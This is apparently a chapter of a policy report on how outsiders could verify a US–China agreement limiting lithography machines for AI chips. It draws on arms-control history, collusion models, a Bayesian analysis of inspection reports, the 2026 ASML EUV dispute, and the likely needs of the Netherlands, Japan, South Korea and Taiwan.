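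SWP was sceptical in its analysis, written after President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty. It complained that the United States shared its sources only selectively, and doubted that the allies had significant findings of their own. It also recalled that Colin Powell had used false information from an unreliable source to argue for war in Iraq in 2003. At that point, an ally could show loyalty by repeating the American charge but could add little to it.

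A few weeks later, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote in a letter to parliament, published in Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), that the Netherlands could independently (*eigenstandig*) confirm that Russia had developed and was introducing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres. Eckel reported that this appeared to be the first time a NATO ally had publicly corroborated the accusation.

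The ministers did not say how they knew. Dutch intelligence may have collected its own data, or it may have drawn its own conclusion from data others had collected. The second would be weaker evidence, since an error in the American data could mislead both countries. Still, the Dutch government had little reason to invent a violation. It wanted to save the treaty, as its parliament had asked, and a confirmed violation made that harder.

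A week later the *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement* (2018) declared that Russia was in violation. It is hard to say how much of this change was due to the evidence. Trump's announcement, which allies apparently heard about only shortly beforehand, also gave them a reason to show unity, because a public split would have helped Moscow. The Dutch letter is better evidence than the joint statement because the Netherlands had made a factual claim of its own. American briefings had been enough to get allies to express concern, and one ally's own evidence then supported a stronger claim. Bilateral inspection contributed nothing because it had ended 17 years earlier.

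Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that the strongest US–Russian verification systems, including the INF Treaty's, have had no known major failures, because they detected the few serious attempts to cheat. That fairly describes what the United States knew, but an ally without good intelligence had to wait several years after the United States detected the violation for anyone else to confirm it publicly. The treaty ended in August 2019, eight months after the allies agreed that Russia was breaking it.

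Renewed inspections might not have helped much either. SWP points out that the treaty had no procedure for short-notice visits to undeclared sites. The Additional Protocol was supposed to narrow the same gap for the IAEA.

### Published totals and shared photographs

New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that ran from 2011 to February 2026, gave other governments even less information. The two countries told each other the number, types and locations of their weapons, and checked these reports with satellites and on-site inspections. Under Article VII, each country could publish the totals and any data about its own forces, but it needed the other's agreement to publish the locations, site diagrams or individual missile identification numbers of the other's forces.

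Under New START, a Japanese or Polish official could read that Russia had declared fewer than 1,550 deployed warheads, but could not compare the declaration with a satellite picture of a particular base. The assurance came from bilateral inspection, so allies had to ask Washington whether it was satisfied. When Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, it stopped supplying even the totals.

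The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, worked on the opposite principle. Its more than thirty members in Europe and North America agreed to let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their whole territory and take photographs. A country without a suitable aircraft could borrow one or join another member's flight. Officials from the country being photographed were on board, so both sides knew what the cameras had recorded, and every member could obtain copies of the images. SWP proposed using such flights to look for the 9M729. The flights could not have measured the missile's range, but they could have shown new launchers, garages and depots to all the members at once.

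The cameras used under the Open Skies Treaty could distinguish objects about 30 centimetres apart, while American spy satellites can pick out much finer detail. When the Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would withdraw from the treaty, supporters of the decision argued that commercial satellites made the flights unnecessary. The administration's main complaint was that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia.

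European members shared that complaint but stayed in the treaty. France, Germany, the Netherlands and several others issued a joint statement regretting the US decision to leave and promising to keep carrying out the treaty, which they considered useful for security in Europe. The United States left that November. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass images to Washington. It did not get the guarantees it wanted and left in December 2021.

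The European reaction suggests that smaller states valued the right to collect evidence themselves, even when a powerful ally had better evidence. German or Swedish crews could take photographs without Washington deciding what they saw, as it could with its satellite images, and their governments could discuss those photographs openly. Russia's demand shows that an inspected country might resist such an arrangement because observers could share what they had seen with a rival.

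Lithography machines are indoors, so aerial photographs would not assure allies in the same way, though they might help someone find a hidden fab. An ally would need other evidence of its own, and the Dutch, through ASML, have more of it than most.

### Allies on one side only

These arrangements worked for outsiders mainly because many of them were allies of an inspecting power. Japan could write to Reagan, and the Netherlands could ask for a briefing. If a lithography regime followed the same pattern, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would still have that access to Washington. Taiwan has close ties with the United States but no defence treaty.

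China has no comparable group of friendly governments that would receive its findings in confidence, question them and then decide whether to endorse them. Its only formal treaty ally is North Korea. The Soviet Union had missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and officials of both countries could join the escorts when Americans came to inspect. Chinese lithography machines are in China, so no ally would host inspections of them.

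This would make outside opinion lopsided. If the United States accused China of hiding machines, several US allies with capable intelligence services would examine the charge, and some might confirm it. But it is hard to think of a government that could check a Chinese accusation against the United States and would be willing to say publicly that Beijing was right.

In the INF dispute, Russia claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. When members of the German parliament asked about the launchers, their government referred them to an earlier answer and to the US State Department's own account. NATO's foreign ministers declared in December 2018 that the United States had always complied fully. They may well have been right, and SWP thought the dispute was over how to interpret the treaty rather than over hidden facts. But a government in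 Brazil or Indonesia could not have told from these statements whether any ally had investigated Russia's claim.

Such a government would have the same difficulty with a lithography regime. The Netherlands might hold sales records that supported a Chinese complaint about machines in the United States, but it would have to be willing to contradict its most important ally.

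## When should an outsider believe a rival's clean report?

If the United States announced that China had kept to its limits on lithography machines, a sceptical official in The Hague or Jakarta would have one good reason to believe it. Washington would gain a lot from being able to report a violation. Proof of Chinese cheating would help it persuade the Dutch to tighten export controls and give it grounds to drop its own limits. China would gain in similar ways from catching the United States. A government that passes up such an advantage has probably found no violation.

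The argument works only if inspectors find most violations and their government then announces them. Inspectors can miss some, and even when a government has evidence of a violation, it may stay silent to win a concession, to keep the other side from responding with evidence of its own, or to protect an intelligence source.

### Missed violations

Inspectors will miss some violations because the country they inspect has good reasons to limit what they see. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. The monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. But inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn about whatever else is nearby, and if they learn too much, their government may prefer to exploit the information rather than keep the agreement. A deal is therefore possible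 only if

least monitoring that deters cheating ≤ most monitoring that is safe to allow

Coe and Vaynman expect this to fail more often when the restricted item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors must visit more places and look more closely. They also expect more failures when the same buildings hold other secrets. By their reasoning, a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium is fairly easy to verify, because production takes a few large plants. A ban only on making the material into weapons would be much harder to verify, because states could do that quickly at any of many military bases.

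Lithography machines are large and few, like enrichment plants, but the same machine can print both permitted and forbidden chips. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that governments want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman think inspections are less risky where civilian firms own the sites, but this is less reassuring for chipmaking because a fab's most valuable secrets include the settings of the machines that inspectors would examine.

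Washington and Beijing might accept fairly weak inspections because each also has spies and satellites, but most outsiders would have only the inspections. Outsiders also have to worry that a rival could detect a violation and keep quiet. The model leaves this out because it treats the result of monitoring as a public signal.

### Trading silence for a concession

The French economist Jean Tirole studied a similar problem inside firms in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). He describes three levels: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent. In one example, an engineer samples the pieces a worker has made and reports the number of faulty ones to the owner, who sees only that the pieces arrive.

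The owner can easily get an honest report if he can observe every payment. He pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and cuts the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults. But if the engineer and the worker can make payments the owner cannot see, both gain when the engineer reports fewer faults and they share the money this saves the worker. In the extreme case, the report becomes worthless and the owner has no reason to hire an engineer.

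In a lithography regime, outsiders would be in the owner's position, with the United States as the engineer and China as the worker. The roles would reverse for inspections of American fabs. The hidden payment might be a tariff cut, and Tirole expects most such payments not to be in money. He also argues that long relationships make these coalitions easier to sustain, and Washington and Beijing will bargain with each other for decades. Outsiders would be worse off than the owner because they cannot set the inspectors' pay or dismiss them.

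Unlike Tirole's engineer, who cares only about his income, the United States would itself suffer if China secretly made more AI chips, so China would have to offer it enough to make up for that harm. Tirole recognises that a supervisor who takes all the gains and losses from the agent's work has no reason to collude, but the United States would bear only part of the loss. In 1986 it was ready to leave half of the Soviet SS-20s in Asia in place, until Japan objected. It might likewise accept a concession in return for ignoring a violation that mainly hurt Taiwan or South Korea.

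The two governments could also collude before there was a finding to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to supervisors who take a payment to stop monitoring. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree in private not to inspect a certain fab. The clean report would then be literally true, and inspectors would have no suppressed finding to leak.

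Sometimes a government keeps quiet without any payment because it expects disclosure to do harm. Coe and Vaynman mention the risk that evidence of one state's cheating will weaken other states' reasons to comply. This risk influenced American policy in 1969, when President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret. American officials doubted they could make Israel give up its weapons, and feared that if everyone knew about them, Arab states would seek their own or ask for Soviet protection. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Washington was keeping quiet about the kind of activity it was trying to stop, though not about a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had not signed. A few years later, American officials leaked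 their suspicions about South Korea, where they expected pressure to work, and in 1976 South Korea suspended its programme.

A clean report may be least reliable in the cases that matter most. If Washington found a large hidden fab it couldn't shut down, it might stay silent for fear that an announcement would encourage other countries to build their own.

### Evidence on both sides

Suppose American inspectors have found unregistered machines in a Chinese fab, and Chinese inspectors know that an American fab has exceeded its ceiling. Either government could embarrass the other, but would then be embarrassed itself, and the quarrel might end an agreement that both still find useful. Both could stay silent without negotiating, because each guesses that the other would retaliate.

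In an earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to make reluctant states accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This was feasible because most states complied voluntarily. According to the article, the superpowers had learned from early experience that allies with their own nuclear weapons were harder to manage.

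This history shows that two governments can be enemies on most issues and still act together against third countries. It is weaker evidence that Washington and Beijing would cover up for each other's violations, because the superpowers colluded to enforce a rule that most other governments wanted, not to let each other break one.

Two reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017) had doubts that also apply to China. The historian Leopoldo Nuti thought the superpowers came together mainly because each could now destroy the other, and because Moscow worried about West Germany. Julia Macdonald, a political scientist, asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* suggests that collusion has become harder, because competition among the United States,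 China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that supported the treaty. If Nuti is right, though, cooperation depends mainly on whether the two powers fear the same thing. A shared fear of losing control of AI might lead them to cooperate, and make them reluctant to let one violation ruin the agreement.

### Protecting intelligence sources

Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often hold back evidence of violations because publishing it would reveal how they collected it. If American intelligence learned about a hidden fab from an engineer who worked there, publishing the details could get the engineer arrested. An international organisation can help if it can keep secrets, by analysing the evidence and acting on it without publishing it.

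This kind of silence would affect some outsiders more than others. Washington might privately brief the Dutch and Japanese governments, as it briefed NATO allies about the 9M729 missile, while Brazil and Indonesia received only the clean report. The report might even be accurate, if it covered only what inspectors found on their visits.

### How much a clean report should change an outsider's mind

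Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much these reasons for silence matter. All the inputs below are illustrative, because nobody knows how often either power would cheat or how often the other would disclose it.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China is violating the agreement. Suppose also that American inspectors detect 80 percent of violations, and that the US government discloses 90 percent of those and never makes a false accusation. The calculation is easiest to follow with 1,000 such cases.

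1. China cheats in 200 cases and complies in 800.
2. In the 200 cases of cheating, inspectors detect 160 violations and miss 40.
3. Washington discloses 144 of the 160 and keeps quiet about 16.
4. A clean report appears in all 800 cases of compliance, in the 40 where inspectors missed the violation and in the 16 where Washington hid it. That makes 856.
5. China is cheating in 56 of those 856 cases, or about 6.5 percent.

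The same calculation as a formula is

P(violation | clean report) = p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)]

where p is the chance of a violation before the report, d the share of violations that inspectors detect, and r the share of detections that their government discloses. The product dr is the share of all violations that outsiders hear about, here 72 percent.

If the inspectors are just as good as before but Washington discloses only 30 percent of the violations they detect, outsiders hear about 48 of the 200 violations. The other 152 are among the 952 clean reports, so the chance of a violation after a clean report is still about 16 percent, and the outsider has learned very little.

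Now replace them with an outside inspector who has poorer access and detects only half of all violations, but always publishes. This inspector misses 100 violations, so there are 900 clean reports and the chance of a violation is about 11 percent. That is worse than the bilateral report when Washington discloses 90 percent of detections, and better than the one when it discloses 30 percent. The two kinds of inspection are equally informative when

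0.8 × r = 0.5

which gives a disclosure rate of 62.5 percent. Below that rate, the outside inspector's candour is worth more than the American inspectors' better access.

An outsider cannot observe the disclosure rate because it never hears about undisclosed findings. If it thinks rates of 90 and 30 percent are equally likely, it should use the average, 60 percent, which puts the chance of a violation at about 11.5 percent after a clean bilateral report. The starting estimate also matters. An outsider who initially thought China was as likely to cheat as not would still put the chance at 22 percent after a clean report, even with 90 percent disclosure.

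Outsiders do best with both inspections if the outside inspector's chance of catching a violation does not depend on whether the Americans missed or hid it. The inspector then catches half of the violations the bilateral report left out. In the 90 percent case, 28 violations remain among 828 clean results, or about 3.4 percent. In the 30 percent case, 76 remain among 876, or about 8.7 percent.

Much of this benefit disappears if the outside inspector never visits a fab and instead reads everything the American inspectors collected. He can uncover what Washington hid, but not the 40 violations that left no trace in the data. Suppose he still catches 100 violations, all among the 160 the Americans detected. The chance of a violation is then about 5.4 percent in the 90 percent case and 9.3 percent in the other. Even if he noticed everything in the files, the chance could not fall below 4.8 percent.

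Letting the two governments choose what to hand over would be worse. They could remove evidence of any violation they had decided to hide. The second report would then add nothing to the first, although a reader might count it as independent confirmation.

| What the outsider has | Chance of a violation if Washington discloses 90% | Chance if it discloses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 20% | 20% |
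| Clean bilateral report | 6.5% | 16% |
| Clean report from the outside inspector alone | 11% | 11% |
| Both, with independent evidence | 3.4% | 8.7% |
| Both, with the outside inspector reading all the American data | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Both, with the outside inspector reading only what the two governments select | 6.5% | 16% |

These figures cover cheating by one side. A joint report is less reassuring if each government keeps quiet whenever both hold evidence against each other. Suppose each side independently has a 20 percent chance of cheating, each has an 80 percent chance of detecting the other's cheating, and each otherwise discloses 90 percent of what it detects. Before the report, the chance that both are cheating is 4 percent. After a clean report, it is still about 3.8 percent. It would have fallen to about 0.4 percent if the governments had kept to the 90 percent disclosure rate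 even when both held evidence. The report therefore gives an outsider almost no information about whether both powers are cheating, which is probably the case an outsider would fear most.

### Why neutrality helps

The example makes the large assumption that the outside inspector always publishes. In *Coercion Through IOs*, the political scientist Thompson gives one reason to expect more candour from a neutral institution. He asks why powerful states seek UN approval before using force when they could act alone. Part of his answer comes from research on committees in the US Congress. A committee tells other legislators more when its members' views lie on both sides of the average. Approval from a like-minded group gives outsiders little information, because the group would have approved anyway. Thompson applies this to the Security Council, whose fifteen members have very different interests,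 and contrasts it with a "coalition of the willing".

Washington is inclined to suspect China and Beijing to defend it, with most outsiders somewhere in between, so a clean report that both accept would be credible if those leanings decided its content. But both governments may want to save the agreement. If that wish decides the content instead, both have a reason to hide violations, and outsiders have less reason to believe the report. A neutral inspectorate would need members who would lose something from a cover-up, such as governments whose chip companies compete with Chinese and American ones.

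Thompson also argues that a powerful state shows limited ambitions when it accepts the delay and scrutiny that come with an international organisation, because a more aggressive state would refuse them. Likewise, if Washington and Beijing agreed to admit an outside inspector, they would risk exposing any side deal, so their willingness would itself reassure outsiders.

His theory's assumptions about governments fit lithography less well. He assumes that leaders are already well informed about security matters and mainly need to learn what the powerful state intends, while the public abroad lacks facts and looks for a shortcut. In a January 2003 poll that he cites, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. Many governments would know as little about lithography as those Canadians did about Iraq's weapons,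 so they would need the shortcut too.

Thompson also writes about getting a policy approved, which requires votes rather than the evidence an inspectorate needs. If an outsider starts with a 20 percent estimate that a rival is cheating, a clean report from an inspector who publishes everything but catches only 10 percent of violations would lower that estimate to about 18 percent.

### False accusations

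The example assumed that the United States never accuses China falsely. Coe and Vaynman make the same assumption in their model, where monitoring can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. But a rival that gains from exposing a real violation would also gain from inventing one, so its hostility makes its accusations less believable even though it makes its clean reports more believable.

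In the 1,000 cases above, 90 percent disclosure produces 144 true accusations. If Washington also falsely accuses China in 5 percent of the 800 cases where China complies, it makes 40 false accusations, and about 78 percent of all accusations are true. At a rate of 20 percent, it makes 160 false accusations, and fewer than half of all accusations are true. Clean reports lose much less reliability, because even at the 20 percent rate the chance of a violation after a clean report rises only from 6.5 to about 8 percent.

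An accusation can also be sincere and wrong. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, mostly by presumption, that the programmes were continuing. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them, because Iraq had been good at hiding things. But analysts who expect to find no evidence whether or not a country is cheating cannot learn anything from a search that finds none. A Chinese or American chipmaker that kept inspectors away from a machine to protect its production methods might face the same suspicion.

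An outside inspector with poor access could do little to clear the accused. Suppose Washington falsely accuses China in 20 percent of the cases where China complies, and it has just made an accusation. The chance of a violation is then about 47 percent. If the inspector finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 31 percent, because this inspector misses half of all real violations. To clear China, the inspector would need access to the building that the accusation was about.

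## What would Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea need to see?

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told senior ASML executives that one of the company's EUV machines might be in China. The Netherlands has barred such exports since 2019, so even one machine there would have been a serious breach. On 19 June ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*.

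Senior US officials, speaking anonymously, accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment, which the company denies. The US government published no evidence. The officials said their information was too sensitive to share, and the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Gore-Langton (2026) points out in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that Washington had aired similar suspicions before without producing evidence.

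ASML relied on its own records. In May its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said in an interview reposted by AIChief that the company knew where all its EUV tools were. According to *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, each one is either running at a customer that ASML monitors, or ASML has dismantled it and taken it back. The company added that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, so nobody could move or run one unnoticed.

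An outsider had reason to be wary of both ASML and Washington. ASML would be in serious trouble if it had lost a machine. Techzine reported that Washington was then pressing the Dutch not to renew licences for DUV machines bound for China. A suspected leak helped Washington's case. No public finding from either government is known.

### Who could have settled it

Washington could have proved its claim by identifying the building, since a single machine would have broken the ban. It could also have shown its evidence privately to the Dutch, as it did with NATO allies over the 9M729 missile, and may have done so.

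Disproving the claim would have taken a full count:

machines missing = machines shipped − machines seen at customers − machines confirmed dismantled

Unlike the balance for a uranium plant, this one has no measurement error, because each machine is either present or absent. But auditors would have to see every machine. If ASML had shipped 300 and one was missing, auditors who visited 30 at random would have only a 10 percent chance of noticing. If ten were missing, the chance would be about 66 percent. Seeing all 300 is feasible because they stand in a fairly small number of fabs.

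ASML says that all those fabs are outside China and that most are in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could have confirmed which machines they had, and the Dutch government could have checked their answers against ASML's records, all without Chinese permission. American inspectors in China would have had to search a very large country for one machine. The chipmakers and the Dutch government were therefore better placed to resolve this dispute than the United States or China would have been under a bilateral regime.

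There is no public sign that anyone organised such a count. Shah and colleagues quote the Dutch foreign ministry on its licensing rules and strict enforcement, but not on whether it had looked for a missing machine. The Dutch government had publicly reached its own conclusion about a Russian missile in 2018, and it could have known much more about a machine built in Veldhoven.

A full count of ASML's machines would have cleared the company without showing that China had no EUV machine. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype in China. Lutnick's suspicion and ASML's denial could both have been correct if American intelligence had detected signs of a Chinese machine and mistaken it for a Dutch one. This is speculation, and nothing public connects Lutnick's suspicion to the prototype.

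### What suppliers know

A supplier knows who bought a machine and where its engineers installed it. After installation, it learns how the machine is being used through servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of other chipmaking tools, keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate tools, do preventive maintenance and swap parts. These staff know whether a machine is running and roughly how heavily it is used.

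Orders for spare parts are a second source of evidence, because some parts wear out with use. One is the laser in a DUV machine, usually supplied by Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton, which is Japanese. If a fab declares 40 immersion machines and each normally needs two laser modules a year, it should order about 80 a year. If it orders 100, its machines may be running a quarter harder than usual, ten undeclared machines may be using the other 20, or the fab may be building up a stock. An inspector couldn't tell which from the order alone, but could use it to decide what to ask.

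Records from different companies can also be checked against each other. Lithography machines in modern fabs are normally joined to a coater/developer, the tool that spreads the light-sensitive coating on the wafer and develops it after exposure. Tokyo Electron makes most of these. If ASML's records showed 40 immersion machines in a building and Tokyo Electron's showed 50 matching coater/developers, the difference would need to be explained. No government is known to have made this comparison, and the companies treat such data as confidential.

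According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers for China locally, and subcontractors are common. A Chinese engineer who reported an undeclared machine to ASML could get into trouble at home. Suppliers' records are therefore probably more reliable about sales than about anything a local engineer would have to volunteer.

### What suppliers do not know

Sales records don't show what happens to a machine after it is sold. A Chinese fab can resell an older DUV machine to another firm, which can move it to a different building and keep it running with parts from unauthorised vendors. ChinaTalk describes such vendors as rampant in the industry. ASML would notice that the first owner had stopped asking for service, but might not learn why.

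Stockpiled machines are also harder to track, because a machine in a crate needs no laser modules. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. It also reports that "over 300" ASML systems are operating in China, which looks low given that Chinese buyers received roughly 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone. That count may leave out simpler models. ASML presumably has the right number, but outsiders who rely on the press do not.

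Servicing also reveals only machines that are running, so ASML wouldn't get a maintenance call for an EUV machine that someone had taken apart to copy. Fouquet doubts the reports of reverse engineering because, he says, nobody can copy a machine without having one, and China has none. His argument depends on an accurate inventory of EUV machines.

Foreign suppliers know very little about Chinese-built machines. They would see an occasional order for lenses, lasers or other components, and hear from former colleagues. Chinese developers also present some of their work in public. Bits&Chips reported in October 2026 that a Chinese startup had shown a prototype EUV light source of 15 watts. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. The prototype is a long way from a factory tool, because a weak source means few wafers an hour.

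### The Netherlands

Washington has pressed all four governments to follow its chip controls since the Biden years, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. None of them is known to have said what it would want from a lithography regime, so their needs have to be inferred from their interests and from what they have said in other disputes, where the Dutch have said the most.

Their main dispute with Washington is over the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would work as follows:

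1. Within 90 days, American agencies list the equipment that China cannot yet match and the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips.
2. Washington asks allies that make such equipment to ban its sale to China, and to require licences for servicing tools in the listed fabs.
3. After 240 days, which the commerce secretary can extend once by up to 60, the agencies certify that every such ally has complied or name those that have not.
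4. The United States then applies its own controls to equipment from the countries named.

The last step relies on a claim of authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Under the House text, any American content is enough, so that authority would almost certainly cover ASML's machines. According to news reports, the version Congress was negotiating in November would give allies 150 days instead of 240.

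On 18 November IO+, citing Politico, reported that the Dutch government had formally rejected the MATCH Act and called its reach beyond American territory "unacceptable". Eight days later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if Congress passed the bill, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, Reuters). He objected that the bill also covers technology that cannot make AI chips (Xinhua 2026, *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act*). He found it inconsistent that Washington still lets some advanced AI chips go to China while it asks allies to do more.

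Supporters of the MATCH Act want to attach it to the annual defence act. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, cites a senior European official who said the White House had described the bill to the EU as purely Congress's initiative. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill too broad and expected it might slip to 2027. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to lobby against it.

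Money is part of the Dutch objection. ASML earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26 and 36 percent of its revenue, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The company expects China to account for about 20 percent of revenue in 2026 (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). ASML's finance chief has warned that a complete ban on servicing in China would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

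Given this record, the Dutch would probably worry that Washington might use a lithography regime to justify further controls. An American inspector who saw an ASML machine printing AI chips in a Chinese fab would produce evidence for another bill like the MATCH Act, even if the agreement allowed that use. The Dutch might also want protection against accusations like Lutnick's. A procedure requiring accusers to show someone their evidence would have spared ASML from having to prove a negative.

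The Netherlands can check Chinese declarations of ASML machines better than any other government, but only if it sees the declarations. A published total would be of little use, because if China declared 400 immersion machines and ASML had sold 420, the Dutch could not tell whether the missing 20 had been scrapped, resold or hidden. With serial numbers, they could identify those 20 and say where ASML had last serviced them. They would still need others to tell them about Chinese-built machines and what each machine was printing.

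Their own findings would be more believable when they reported a violation than when they reported compliance. Washington could dismiss a Dutch statement that China had complied, because that finding would help ASML's business. Other governments could take a Dutch report of a violation more seriously because it would threaten that business.

### Japan

Under the same bill, Japan's Nikon and Canon could lose business in China. So could Tokyo Electron, which services its equipment in Chinese fabs, including some that make advanced chips. The Japanese government has said much less about the bill publicly than the Dutch government has.

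China has also put direct pressure on Japan. On 29 June 2026 its commerce ministry placed 20 Japanese organisations on an export control list and another 20 on a watch list. *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026) reports that the second group was put on the watch list because China could not verify who would use certain goods, or for what. In September Beijing made importers of dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical, pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent on supplies from Japan. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that China called this a provisional anti-dumping measure and that Tokyo protested.

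Japan's main worry about a lithography regime is therefore likely to be both military and commercial. Japan is close to China and would want to know that limits on AI hardware were holding. It might also fear that Washington would accept terms that were good enough for Americans but not for Japan, as it nearly did in 1986 over Soviet missiles in Asia. And if Japanese companies supplied evidence against China, Beijing could easily punish them with more duties.

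The Japanese government could ask for a wider range of records than its modest share of the lithography market suggests. Nikon and Canon know where they sold their machines. Tokyo Electron's coaters and Gigaphoton's lasers work with ASML's machines, so their records could be used to check a Dutch count without ASML's data. Japan and the Netherlands would therefore be each other's best partners for checking their counts.

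Japan would still depend on others for information about anything inside buildings where its companies have no staff. It would also want to see American declarations. A regime that asked Japan to restrain its own suppliers to keep China below a limit would be hard to defend in Tokyo if nobody outside the United States could check whether the Americans were keeping to theirs. Nikon and ASML have not published which of their machines in the United States make AI chips, and they probably don't know.

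### South Korea

South Korea buys immersion and EUV lithography machines but does not make them. Its interest lies in Samsung and SK Hynix, which have many lithography machines at home and own large plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM, or working memory, in Wuxi. AI chips need stacks of fast DRAM beside the processor, so an agreement on AI hardware might well cover memory plants as well as logic fabs.

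These companies already depend on both the United States and China. American rules restrict what equipment may enter their Chinese plants. Washington gave the plants a standing exemption in 2023, withdrew it at the end of 2025 and replaced it with yearly permits. Beijing decides almost everything else about how the plants operate. A lithography regime would add inspections by both governments.

The Koreans would probably fear leaks most. CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker, competes directly with Korean chipmakers, and a Chinese inspector who read the settings of Samsung's machines could learn things that CXMT would pay for. American inspectors would be only slightly more welcome, since the American company Micron competes in the same market. Seoul would want to know in advance what inspectors could copy and afterwards what they had copied, and a report of no violations would include neither.

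South Korea has an unusual way to test the regime, because Samsung owns a plant in Xi'an and knows how many machines it has there and how many wafers each exposes. If the American inspectors' count for that plant was wrong, or if they missed a machine that Samsung had moved, Seoul would know that their methods were poor. It could run the same test on Chinese inspectors at Samsung's plant in Texas. A good result would be weaker evidence, because inspectors who did well in Xi'an, where nobody had a reason to hide anything, might still fail at a Chinese-owned fab whose managers were trying to deceive them.

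Seoul cannot see into those Chinese-owned fabs, which matter most to it as both a neighbour and a competitor, and it has no lithography sales records to use instead. It could ask the Dutch or Japanese, who are fellow members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, reports that the Netherlands joined in June. But the group exists to coordinate supply chains and reduce reliance on China, so Beijing would see evidence that came through it as partisan.

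### Taiwan

TSMC operates more EUV machines than any other company, nearly all of them in Taiwan. It also makes less advanced chips in Nanjing and Shanghai, and its first Arizona fab began making 4-nanometre chips in late 2024. A lithography regime that covered only fabs in the United States and China would exclude most of TSMC's EUV machines.

Including Taiwan would first raise the political question of who should declare TSMC's lithography machines. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would object to a Taiwanese declaration that looked like the act of a state. Taipei would reject a declaration by Beijing and would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials into the fabs. The United States could declare the machines on Taiwan's behalf, but it would then be negotiating with Beijing about Taiwan, which Taiwan fears.

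In December 1978 the United States gave Taipei only hours' notice before announcing that it would recognise Beijing. Congress responded in 1979 with the Taiwan Relations Act, which kept arms sales going. ChinaTalk argues that the law limited later bargaining between Washington and Beijing, because the president could no longer trade those sales away. It expects the MATCH Act to protect chip controls in the same way, although the House text would expire after five years. A Taiwanese official might therefore welcome the MATCH Act for the same reason the Dutch dislike it, though Taipei has not said so.

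Taiwan has evidence of its own. TSMC can account for its machines, and it trained many of the engineers whom Chinese companies want to hire. Taiwanese investigators pursue illegal recruitment, and in March 2025 they accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa as a front for such recruitment. A hidden fab would need experienced staff, so a sudden wave of hiring might be an early clue, though it would not reveal where the fab was.

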